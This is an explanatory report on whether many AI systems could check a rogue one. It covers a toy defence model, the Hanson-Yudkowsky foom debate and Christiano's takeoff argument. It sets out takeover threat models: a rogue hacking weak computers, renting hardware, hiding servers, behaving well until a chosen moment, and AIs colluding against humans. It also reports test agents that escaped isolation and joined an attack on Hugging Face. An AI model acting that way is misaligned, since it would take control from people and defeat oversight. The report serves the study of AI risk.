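# The argument that many AI systems would check a rogue one

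## The argument and its premises

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. People disagree widely about how likely it is. Those who think it unlikely often argue that a dangerous AI system would exist alongside others of similar ability, that most of these would be working for people, and that those people would use them to find and stop the dangerous one.

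Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once defended this view by comparing AIs to human society, where most people are good and together contain the few who are not. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter on how humans and AIs might live under shared rules, quotes his expectation that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". It also quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's 1988 suggestion that "AI systems can control AI systems". In a recent version of the argument, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) calls for developers to "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs".

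Critics often call this the "balance of power" argument. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky lists it among the most common objections he hears to the title's claim. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) mentions a strategy of playing AIs against each other, but only to note that such interactions are hard to formalise.

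People who make the argument can grant that some AI systems will turn out dangerous, but they deny that humanity would lose everything from a single failure. The rival plan is to build one supremely capable system and get its design right. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that if that system's aims are subtly wrong, there is no second system to act as a check.

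### Terms

A *rogue AI* is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not authorise and that resists correction. A faulty program that accepts correction is not rogue, nor is a system that breaks into a bank on a criminal's instructions, because it is doing what its user wants. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that the danger comes from systems that can act in the world without a human checking whether their actions are acceptable. A system's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. A *defender* is an AI system, together with the people who run it, that could help to detect or stop a rogue.

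Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, defines *takeover* in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). On his definition, AI systems have taken over when they make the decisions on Earth as humans do today, and when anyone who wanted to stop them would have as little effect as a lone person trying to stop the US military. The definition does not require extinction, although Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. The argument therefore has to show that people stay in charge, because mere survival under a group of rival AI systems would not count as success.

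A *singleton*, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's usage, is a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, which could be a world government or a machine. Naam uses the word more narrowly in his essay *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, where it means one extremely powerful AI built by the most trustworthy people, who were also the first to build one. He contrasts it with a "Plural" world in which people have broad access to many models.

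A *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else, would allow someone to create a singleton. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines such an advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely, so a temporary lead does not qualify.

In a *multipolar world*, several AI systems or their owners hold comparable power. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), adds that the systems must have different goals and that none of them can destroy or control the others. Many servers running the same model therefore do not make a world multipolar.

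### Five premises

The argument needs all of the following to hold at once.

1. No system gains a decisive lead. Without this the others are too weak to stop the leader, however many they are and whomever they serve.
2. Enough of the others are reliable, in the sense that they do what their principals ask when the task is to oppose a rogue. Otherwise the world has plenty of capable systems and no defence.
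3. Defenders at rough parity can stop a rogue. (Rough parity means that no system is far more capable than the next few.) If attack is much easier than defence, one attacker can do harm that many equals cannot prevent.
4. The defenders act in time. A force that looks large enough on paper is useless if it arrives after the rogue has won.
5. The defenders do not join the rogue. If they do, the numbers that ought to protect people count against them.

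Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether one system could pull ahead of the whole world, and the question is still open. Wu gives a reason to doubt that it could. The United States had nuclear weapons before anyone else and did not come to rule the world, partly because a rival needs only enough strength to resist, which usually takes less time to build than the means to dominate. This analogy assumes that the rival has the time. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes how a small initial lead in AI could compound into a much larger one. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano thinks there is roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow, and that ten years of AI progress could fit into one. At that pace, a competitor three months behind would trail by what used to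 be two and a half years of progress, so a gap that looks like parity now might not be parity then.

The premise that the systems are reliable partly conflicts with the premise that there is no leader. One way to stop any company from pulling ahead is to keep several at the same level, but *Could a company overpower nations* notes that this is in tension with reducing the risk of takeover, since closely matched companies can spare less time for safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that an AI aligned with its designers' aims may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

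Whether equals can defend against one another depends largely on what kind of technology AI is. Naam thinks it resembles the printing press far more than the nuclear bomb. He expects software defence to win in the long term, though attackers are ahead for now because defenders are slow to deploy their tools. He says he would change his mind if there were good reason to believe that one AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. A reader of Naam's earlier essay had replied that diversity is no comfort in itself, and asked him to imagine a world with a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Naam and his reader could agree on how many AIs there will be and still disagree about the danger.

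Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would always have time to use them. In Cold Takes he compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, in which people quickly start fighting once they see a chance of winning together. He bases his main answer to the balance-of-power argument on the same comparison. If AIs collectively have goals different from ours and are willing to coordinate, he argues, the number of companies that own them doesn't matter, only the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

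The Hindustan Times editorial *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI test agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. This is some evidence that agents will join one another's misbehaviour, but it is much weaker evidence about systems from rival companies, since all of these agents belonged to one developer.

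### Three versions of the argument

People who say that "AIs will check each other" may mean quite different things, which this report calls policing, rivalry and resilience.

In Altman's version, policing, most AIs are on the side of people and restrain the minority that are not. David Dalrymple, who until recently directed a British government research programme on AI safety, has given this version more structure. The notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* describe his plan for a coalition of aligned AIs in which no single defector matters. Ideally it would have between five and thirty-one centres of power that differ in their instructions, cultures and model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). Craig Kaplan, who builds collective-intelligence systems, similarly claims in Shapira's *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom)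 Below 0.01%* that a network of AIs is safer because its members can check each other's work faster than humans can think. Policing depends heavily on reliability. If most systems are on the side of people, collusion is a smaller worry, because they have little reason to join a rogue.

The version of the argument based on rivalry does not require the AIs to be good. The Foresight Institute's chapter models it on the US Constitution, whose framers set institutions with conflicting ends against one another because they did not expect angels to run them. Agents with different goals "hold each other in check" in the same way. Each is a small player that benefits from the common rules, so each has a reason to resist anyone who tries to overturn them. This version can hold even if many AIs turn out to have aims of their own, provided that those aims conflict and that the AIs prefer fighting or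 trading under rules to making a deal that harms humans.

The argument has another gap. Rivalry protects the AIs from one another, but it protects people only if people still hold some power that the AIs must respect. Wu thinks competition among AIs is, on balance, safer for humanity than rule by one, but describes a worst case in which many AIs govern, keep humans as slaves while they are useful, and later let them die of neglect. The balance of power among the AIs is intact in that world, yet it still counts as a takeover by Christiano's definition.

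In the resilience version, AIs need not confront each other as agents. Human institutions use AI as a tool to harden software, spot intrusions and recover from damage, so that a rogue's attack does limited harm. Naam's Plural world is mostly of this kind. So is part of the scheme of the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, which the Hungarian news site Origo's *Négy módszer az ellen, hogy az AI elpusztítsa az emberiséget* (2026) summarises as four layers:

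- aligning the AI's goals with human interests;
- limiting what it can do if alignment fails;
- defending infrastructure with AI;
- preparing for the case in which everything else has failed.

The security entrepreneur Zack Korman is even more confident. In Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, he argues that bad events can fall well short of extinction, and that people then have a chance to stop things, by force if necessary.

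Resilience seems to require little trust in the AIs, since people can test a software patch without trusting the system that wrote it. But *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, which criticises one such defence-based reply to a takeover scenario, points out that the defensive technologies would come from AIs, which could fail to produce them or produce poor versions. A vaccine against an unfamiliar pathogen, or a monitoring system that must catch a cleverer opponent, is harder to test than a patch. Resilience also depends on the harm coming in incidents small enough to learn from.

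Confusing the policing and rivalry versions of the argument leads to bad inferences, because the same evidence can affect them differently. Evidence that AIs often disobey their principals seriously weakens the policing version but barely affects the rivalry version. Evidence that AIs cooperate easily with each other weakens the rivalry version, but it might strengthen the policing version, because reliable systems that cooperate well make a better defence.

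### A toy model

A small calculation illustrates how the premises interact. It does not come from a published source, and its values are assumptions.

Let the capability of all AI systems in the world add up to 1. A rogue holds a share *r*, which leaves 1 − *r* for the rest. A fraction *a* of that remainder is reliable, and defenders mobilise a fraction *m* of the reliable part in time. Attack has an advantage factor *k*, which means that it takes *k* units of defence to offset one unit of attack. Defence holds if

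*a* · *m* · (1 − *r*) > *k* · *r*

The parameter *r* reflects the size of the lead, *a* is the share of the other systems that are reliable, *m* is the share of those reliable systems that mobilise in time, and *k* reflects the balance between attack and defence. Suppose that *a* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.5.

| Rogue's share *r* | Attack advantage *k* | Defence | Attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.43 | 0.25 | defence holds |
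| 0.05 | 10 | 0.43 | 0.50 | defence fails |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.40 | defence fails |

A rogue with a twentieth of the world's capability breaks even when attack is 8.55 times as effective as defence (*k* = 8.55), so it loses if attack is five times as effective and wins if it is ten times as effective. If every copy of a leading model failed together, the rogue might hold a share of 0.4, and defence would then fail even if attack had no advantage.

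The calculation so far assumes that the unreliable tenth of the other systems does nothing. If those systems collude with the rogue instead, its side grows from 0.05 to 0.145 and the break-even *k* drops from 8.55 to just under 3, which removes about two-thirds of the safety margin.

The model also separates independent systems from copies. Imagine *N* equally capable systems that fail independently, one of which goes rogue. Then *r* = 1/*N*, and the condition for defence becomes

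*k* < *a* · *m* · (*N* − 1)

With the same *a* and *m*, three systems can withstand an attack advantage of up to 0.9, ten systems 4.05 and twenty systems 8.55. At the two ends of Dalrymple's range, the limit is 1.8 for five centres of power and 13.5 for thirty-one. The formula doesn't include the number of copies, so a million copies with a shared flaw count as one system.

This matters because there will be many copies but perhaps few independent systems. Cold Takes estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told 80,000 Hours that if a handful of companies each run a million copies of a few top models, "there's basically 10 minds" making almost every decision.

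The present market is no more diverse. According to a 2025 figure in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of the language-model services that businesses bought through programming interfaces. Usage is a poor measure of capability, but it gives a rough sense of scale. If the three split that share evenly and all of one company's systems failed at once, *r* would be about 0.29 and the break-even *k* about 1.1. Counting companies may also overstate how diverse their systems are. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* argues that even hundreds or thousands of leading developers would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

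*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* raises, and then answers, the objection that spreading capability over many agents creates more points of failure and makes oversight harder. The toy model shows when this objection succeeds. If each of twenty systems has an independent 5% chance of going rogue in the same period, the chance that at least one does is 64%, against 5% for a single system. If attack has no advantage, defence fails only when seven or more go rogue and act together, and the chance of that is about 3 in 100,000. If *k* is 5, two rogues acting together are enough, and the chance of two or more is 26%, about five times the risk with a single system. If the two acted separately, so that defenders could deal with them one at a time, defence would hold. Having many systems therefore protects only where attack has at most a modest advantage or the rogues act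 separately.

The model leaves out timing, surprise and geography. A real rogue might earn money, rent hardware and run more copies of itself, which would raise *r* while the defenders are still raising *m*, and the outcome would depend on which grows faster. The model also assumes that defenders know a rogue exists and which system it is. A system that behaved well until a moment of its own choosing would face an *m* much smaller than 0.5. Defensive capability belongs to particular firms and countries, which may not share it, while a rogue can pick the worst-protected power grid or hide its servers in several jurisdictions. The model also uses a single number, *k*, for all of these targets, although the attacker's advantage in stealing a password, for example, may have little to do with its advantage in releasing a virus.

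## The 2008 debate on local and distributed growth

How much of the world's capability a rogue AI could hold depends on how improvements in AI spread. Under *local growth*, rapid improvement stays inside one project or system, which leaves the rest of the world behind. Under *distributed growth*, many projects trade with, copy and build on one another, so they improve together. In a long series of blog posts in late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated which kind of growth to expect. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts, along with a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate at the trading firm Jane Street. "Foom" is slang for an AI rapidly improving its own abilities until it far exceeds everything around it.

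Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this at less than 1% and thought that Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. Hanson's figure covers only that event, not the total risk from AI. He thought the first machine intelligences were more likely to be *ems*, human brains scanned and run as software.

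### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson began by asking readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists reviewing a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another, and it plans to spend millions on rapid rounds of mutual improvement. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own tool developers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of doing this.

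The plan has the same structure as an AI secretly improving itself, but it uses ordinary tools, whose history people can check. Tools often help to improve one another, but Hanson thought such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had been strong and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

The closest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help their makers build better tools. Engelbart led a skilled team that worked on this for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. He never suggested that his team would take over the world, but it had a long head start on the most powerful invention of the century. Yet he lost most of his funding in the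 early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools.

Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled through time to see a demonstration of modern software, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones. The small insights usually build up across a large community of people who make and use the tools, and a closed team cuts itself off from that community. In a 1999 essay that he reposted during the debate, Hanson argued that futurists often mistakenly imagine future factories, colonies and software as self-sufficient, like a small tribe. He granted that isolated groups are becoming more capable, but connected groups are too, and they remain far ahead.

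Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test. He compared the team's work to buying low-interest bonds. Better computer tools made the engineers slightly better at engineering, but not enough to produce the next round of improvements. He argued that an AI that could redesign its own thinking would get a much higher return. Engelbart's project is also a single case, chosen by Hanson. It shows that a good theory, a skilled team and a long lead aren't sufficient, but not that every such plan would fail.

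### What decides the size of the lead

In a post called "Friendliness Factors", Hanson asked a more general question. When several firms compete to make the next version of a product, such as a lawnmower or a phone, what determines how far the best one beats the others? He listed fifteen factors, some of which Yudkowsky had suggested. These six matter most for AI:

| Factor | Meaning | Effect on the winner's lead |
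|---|---|---|
| Cumulative advantage | Winning once brings resources that help a firm to win again | Widens it |
| Grab it first | A resource costs far less to seize and defend than it is worth | Widens it |
| Lumpy design | Quality depends on a few crucial choices more than on many small ones | Widens it |
| Information leaks | Competitors learn about each other's work and copy the best | Narrows it |
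| Shared standards | Designs are similar enough for competitors to use what leaks | Narrows it |
| Interdependence | Firms buy inputs from each other, so suppliers share the winner's gains | Narrows it |

Lumpy design, in which a product depends on only a few decisions, widens the lead because one firm may get all of them right. That is much more likely with three decisions than with ten thousand small ones, where luck averages out because every firm gets some right and some wrong.

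With more competitors, the best firm leads the second-best by less but leads the average firm by more. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of three firms is on average 0.85 standard deviations ahead of the second-best, while the best of thirty is only about 0.43 ahead. The lead over the average firm grows from 0.85 with three firms to about 2.04 with thirty. More competitors therefore help if the second- and third-best systems must stop a rogue, but they are less help to a typical user with a typical system.

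Hanson then compared the great transitions of the past. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other. Farming and industry also spread across the world, but the groups that had them first did not get nearly as far ahead. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking much more easily in the later transitions, partly because people shared more standards. A species cannot copy another's genes by watching it, but people can learn to farm by watching a neighbour plant a field, or learn how a competitor's machine works by taking it apart. He thought this boded well for the future.

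Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list. He thought the most important were cumulative advantage and one he added himself, *recursivity*, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He believed these two explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. The two men therefore largely agreed on what produces a winner but disagreed about how it applied to AI.

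### Yudkowsky's case for local growth

When Hanson presented Engelbart's failure as evidence, Yudkowsky asked how that case differed from the two world takeovers that had succeeded, first by the self-copying molecules from which life descends and later by human brains. The human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees do not equal one human. In the same way, he argued, a thousand scientists who read all the papers in a field and talk to each other do not equal one mind that has read everything and can connect it directly. If this is right, a large population of weaker AIs may be no match for one stronger AI, and adding up their capabilities would overstate the defence's strength.

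His second argument was about recursion. People invented farming, science and computers, but they could not use the proceeds to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve how their neurons process information. An AI could do the equivalent of all three. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described the possible results with a number *k*, which he borrowed from nuclear physics. (It is unrelated to the attack advantage *k* in the toy model.) It stands for the return on intelligence that an AI or an economy reinvests in becoming more intelligent:

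- If *k* is below 1, progress fizzles out. With *k* = 0.5, all the rounds of improvement together never add up to more than twice the first.
- If *k* is slightly above 1, growth is steady and exponential, as it has roughly been in the world economy. With *k* = 1.1, the gain per round is more than 100 times as large after fifty rounds.
- If *k* is far above 1, there is an explosion. With *k* = 2, the gain per round is about a thousand trillion times as large after fifty rounds.

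The worked values are only illustrations, since nobody knows what *k* would be for an AI. Yudkowsky attributes the middle view to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed this. On that view, a single AI contributes only a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, and billions of people and many other AIs contribute the rest, so a system gains less from what it learns about improving itself than from what it can get from everyone else.

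Yudkowsky also thought that AI design was lumpy. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, published about fifteen years after the debate began, scores the two men's predictions. It reports that in 2011 Yudkowsky estimated that about ten insights separated existing AI from superhuman AI, and said that there might be only one or two important ones. Hanson thought that the sizes of insights probably followed something like a power law, with a few large ones and many small ones.

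In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky described how an unremarkable AI might start to grow explosively. In his example, the AI runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that the changes it already has in mind would take fifty years. It studies the code of operating systems and network software, finds flaws, and takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. He thought this might require only fairly simple reasoning about millions of bytes of code, not genius. If the AI ends up with ten thousand times as much computing power but improves itself only ten times faster, fifty years of work becomes five. Each later improvement also applies to a much larger system, so its growth could start to sustain itself. An AI could get the same boost legally by finding profitable work and renting more computers. Either way, it would benefit from getting to computers first, because it could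 then defend them against other AIs.

He also argued that one competitor in a close race could quickly pull far ahead. In one of his examples, ems run at ten thousand times human speed and one country finds a way to make its own think 50% faster. If it does so fifty minutes before its rivals, its ems have almost a year of working time to find the next improvement. In 2008 a laboratory result of this kind gave nobody a sudden advantage, because someone first had to build a factory to exploit it. Yudkowsky used the scenario to show that races become less stable when the competitors can do their own research and manufacturing, though he did not expect it to happen.

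However, the example of the human brain is weaker evidence than it seems, because chimpanzees could not copy human brains. Two of Hanson's strongest equalising factors, leaks and shared standards, were therefore missing. The example shows that one lineage can win when its competitors cannot copy it, but it does not show whether AI projects can copy each other.

### Whether AI projects can share improvements

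Yudkowsky thought that AI systems mostly could not share what they learned or how they improved themselves. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", he pointed out that programmers in 2008 could buy data but not ready-made knowledge to plug into a new AI system, so each system had to do its own learning. He imagined two AIs that both see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so the two in effect think in different languages, even if the same programmers built both. Sharing ideas would be harder still for AIs with different designs. The same barrier would apply to changes in their code, so most of what a system gained by improving itself would stay with that system. General insights would be easier to sell, but he thought that an AI able to understand them could already do AI research, and that by then the intelligence explosion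 would have started.

In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was describing an immature field. New technologies usually appear in many styles and then converge on one that later seems obvious. Some cars once ran on steam, for example, and some post travelled through pneumatic tubes. Visionaries at conferences favour incompatible designs, but companies selling software try much harder to follow standards and reuse each other's work. Hanson also thought that an intelligent system, like a cell or an economy, needs a lot of accumulated content as well as a good structure, which gives an advantage to groups that pool their content. His favourite example was Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand in an enormous database.

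How much AI projects share is also partly up to the people who run them. Hanson warned in "Total Tech Wars" that people can bring about a fight to the finish by expecting one. A group that believes its rivals are committed to total victory will stop sharing with them, and the rivals then have good reason to do the same. Yudkowsky replied that this is true of some technologies but not others, and distinguished three cases:

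- The landscape is smooth, and nobody can take everything even if nobody shares.
- The landscape is somewhat steep. If competitors keep their work secret, one of them pulls ahead and dominates, but sharing keeps them level.
- The landscape has cliffs. After years of sharing, one further discovery can still give a single competitor the option of taking over. A competitor might also leave the agreement and keep its own advances private while it watches everyone else's.

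Expectations can become self-fulfilling only in the middle, somewhat steep case. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology probably fit this case and that AI had cliffs. Hanson said he had not yet seen a good enough argument for treating AI as so different from every earlier technology. The somewhat steep case matters for the balance-of-power argument because having many competitors does not guarantee parity in it. Parity lasts only as long as rivals keep sharing, and each has a reason to stop once it is ahead.

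### What Hanson did not claim

If Hanson was right, a single AI is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world. This supports the first premise of the balance-of-power argument, that no system gains a decisive lead. It does not show that the other AIs would be reliable or would defend people, and Hanson did not claim that they would.

In 2008 he mostly looked to human institutions for safety. He noted that most conflicts in our society happen within systems of peace and property, where winners rarely harm others much by spending their gains. He also suggested that rival projects could buy shares in each other. His model was the board game *Imperial*, in which players are bankers who finance warring nations and can buy control of a hostile nation rather than fight it.

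These measures deal with conflict between projects, which Hanson distinguished from the danger that a new system will rebel against its makers. He thought the makers had fairly strong reasons to prevent a rebellion, and the main danger was overconfidence about how well they controlled the system. He suggested isolating such systems, testing their values and slowing their development near human level. He also allowed that regulation might be justified, since a very destructive system would harm many people besides its makers. He came closest to the idea of AI defenders in these exchanges when he asked, at the end of a post about his doubts, whether fast brain emulations might find it easier to track and manage an explosively growing AI.

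Yudkowsky denied that distributed growth would be enough to keep people safe. Even if many AIs traded improvements and none dominated, he argued, biological humans could not install those improvements, and their neurons would still fire at most about a hundred times a second. He compared humanity to a country that nobody can invest in and that cannot adopt new technology. Economists often point out that a weaker party can still gain by trading with a stronger one, but he answered that trade has transaction costs. An AI that thinks thousands of times faster than a person would spend what feels like a year explaining a problem, only to get a slow and probably wrong answer. He also thought that the AIs might compromise among themselves at humanity's expense.

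Hanson's own growth forecast makes this objection harder to dismiss, because it implies that distributed growth could be fast. He expected the next great transition to take a few years at most and to leave the world economy doubling every week to month. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. In such a world, people who rely on wages or ordinary politics could lose most of their influence even if no single AI wins.

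Some of Hanson's later statements fit this reading. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, a list of his interviews, includes one from August 2023 titled "AIs will be our kids, not our killers". The comparison to children suggests successors that take over from their parents, rather than guards who keep the parents in charge. In his *Overcoming Bias* post "To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI", Hanson asked readers to picture a future in which humanity had permanently prevented any AI that might take control. A reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* took the post to mean that AI would replace humanity, in a future that Hanson finds attractive and most people would call dystopian.

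Hanson's estimate of the chance of extinction is less clear. The scorecard originally put his estimate of AI doom at under 1%, and its readers objected. One recalled him giving about 30% for human extinction within a year of human-level AI, while another thought his estimate was close to 100% over a longer period. These second-hand recollections conflict, but on both accounts it is a mistake to treat his low estimate for a sudden takeover by one system as a prediction that people will be safe. Even a gradual and peaceful handover to many AIs could count as a takeover under Christiano's definition.

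### How the forecasts have fared

The scorecard tried to judge both men by predictions that events had already tested. Its overall verdict was that Hanson had probably done a little better, although readers who weighted the topics differently might call it a tie or a clear win for him. It treated five predictions as fairly easy to judge:

| Question | Who was closer | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
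| Was Cyc a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no | One reader still thought that hand-written knowledge was the right route |
| Would AI come before ems? | Yudkowsky, who said yes | Both men had very wide ranges for the arrival dates |
| Could AIs easily exchange learned knowledge? | Hanson, who said yes | The simplest way of merging models works only if they share their early training |
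| Would improvements in one project help others? | Hanson, who said yes | What one model learns does not automatically improve another |
| Would algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who gave hardware more weight | Better algorithms made the extra computing power useful |

The two questions about sharing bear most directly on whether AI systems will stay at similar levels, and they drew the most objections from readers. The scorecard noted that the many designs of 2008 had given way to neural networks, and largely to one type, the transformer. An improvement to transformers can help with language, speech and images. The scorecard also said that people can adapt a language model to handle pictures without great difficulty, and can sometimes combine two models by averaging their weights. One reader replied that developers still train most new language models from scratch,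 which would be surprising if knowledge were easy to transfer. Readers also discussed averaging, which requires models with a common starting point. Others answered that one model can learn from another's outputs, and that hobbyists were already using text from GPT-4 to train smaller models.

Both sides have a point, because methods and learned weights spread differently. Methods move easily between companies through papers, hardware and software, while weights mostly stay put unless someone steals them or trains a new model on the old one's outputs. Methods matter more for parity, since a competitor that knows how to train a model can produce its own weights. Hanson's prediction was much better on this point, but it depends on methods continuing to leak. The scorecard notes that many people who worry about AI safety want researchers to work in secret because advances build on each other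 so easily. Secrecy might slow everyone down, but by Hanson's reasoning it would also widen the gap between the leader and the rest.

Yudkowsky's forecast about computing power looks poor. In 2008 he guessed that an ordinary desktop computer could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's, and that perhaps even one from 1996 could. One commenter on the scorecard estimated that between 2012 and 2020 algorithms became 44 times as efficient on a standard test, while the computing power behind a large training run grew more than 10,000-fold. Another thought that even the figure of 44 exaggerated the general progress in algorithms. The objection in Yudkowsky's favour was that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from the transformer paper than from a shipment of modern chips, which they would not have known how to use. That is plausible, but he had said that large amounts of computing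 power were unnecessary, and the leading systems have needed them.

Hanson's prediction about what kind of AI would emerge was less accurate. In his 1999 essay he suggested that software might become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single module that could pass as human in conversation. Individual language models now converse fluently on almost any subject, so he seems to have had the order wrong. One reader of the scorecard counted very general AI designs and short timelines as obvious advantages for Yudkowsky, and the importance of computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output as obvious advantages for Hanson. Generality weakens one of Hanson's equalising factors, because specialised AIs would have needed each other's services, as firms need suppliers, but a general system can do more of the work itself.

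The market that developed does not closely resemble either man's picture. No secret project has taken over the world, and the leading developers sell access to their tools, which UberTool planned not to do. But the cost of computing power has kept the number of leading developers small, and three companies dominated sales to businesses in 2025. Hanson's factors can account for this result, since leaks and shared methods keep the leaders close to one another and most others lack the resources to compete.

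The scorecard left two further disputes open. In the first, Yudkowsky thought that good design would make most accumulated human knowledge unnecessary. In 2017 he claimed support from AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. He said it surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge in three days. Hanson called this very small evidence, because his view had always allowed for fast progress by narrow tools. The scorecard added that later systems for more complicated games needed human examples to get started, and that GPT-4 learned from a significant fraction of everything people have written. The second dispute was whether progress would come from a few large insights or many small ones, and the answer depends on what counts as an insight. The transformer looks like a large one, but the scorecard cites Altman as saying that GPT-4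 improved on GPT-3 in hundreds of little ways.

All this evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research. Yudkowsky expected the fastest growth to begin when an AI could do AI research itself, so progress up to 2023 is a much better test of his views on sharing and computing power than of his views on recursion. Hanson's record is good evidence about competition between human-led projects, but weaker evidence about a project whose researchers are copies of its own AI, because such a project would no longer depend on a large outside community for its small insights.

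The threat to poorly defended computers is also more concrete than it was in 2008, because OpenAI's test agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. But breaking in is only the first step in Yudkowsky's scenario. If capability depends heavily on hardware, stolen machines are worth more to a rogue, but it would also need far more of them than Yudkowsky imagined. The scorecard points out that buying or hijacking so many machines would take time and be easier to notice.

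## Continuous progress and the crowded world

Hanson expected competitors to stay close because they copy and trade with one another. Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, arguing that before anyone built an AI able to take over the world, people would already be using slightly weaker systems widely and at a profit. The first dangerous system would then exist alongside many others that were almost as capable.

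The research group AI Impacts describes *takeoff* as the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. A *continuous takeoff* has no sudden jump, so slightly weaker systems are in wide use at every stage. Most people in this debate call it "slow" or "soft", meaning only that it would take years instead of hours or days. It would count as moderate on Nick Bostrom's scale, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.

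### Christiano's argument

The essay's main steps appear in an online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), where Yudkowsky comments on the essay passage by passage. Christiano reasoned that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. That AI would itself transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better one would.

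He supported the second step with an economic argument. If a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that would only transform the economy, and earned enormous profits for six months. The same reasoning applies to military power. If a system would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a competitor could have spent less at an earlier date, gained a large military advantage, and used it to take the owner's assets. A project can therefore reach a dominant position only if everyone else has passed up a series of very profitable opportunities.

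Christiano also proposed a test, which counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. In the fast scenario he wanted to rule out, annual growth goes from 3% to 3,000% without a period of growth near 30% in between.

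Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate. A continuous takeoff could also be alarming to live through. Another Astral Codex Ten post describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. The post compares this to Mount Everest, which has continuous slopes that nobody would want to ski down.

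The test only indirectly indicates whether rivals will be close. World output could double over four years because a hundred companies run similar systems, or because one company runs all of them. Christiano's argument about money is more useful here because it explains why competitors would have a reason to build the weaker systems themselves.

### How often technology jumps

Katja Grace of AI Impacts made a related case at the same time. She posed the question in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), and her group set out the evidence in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.

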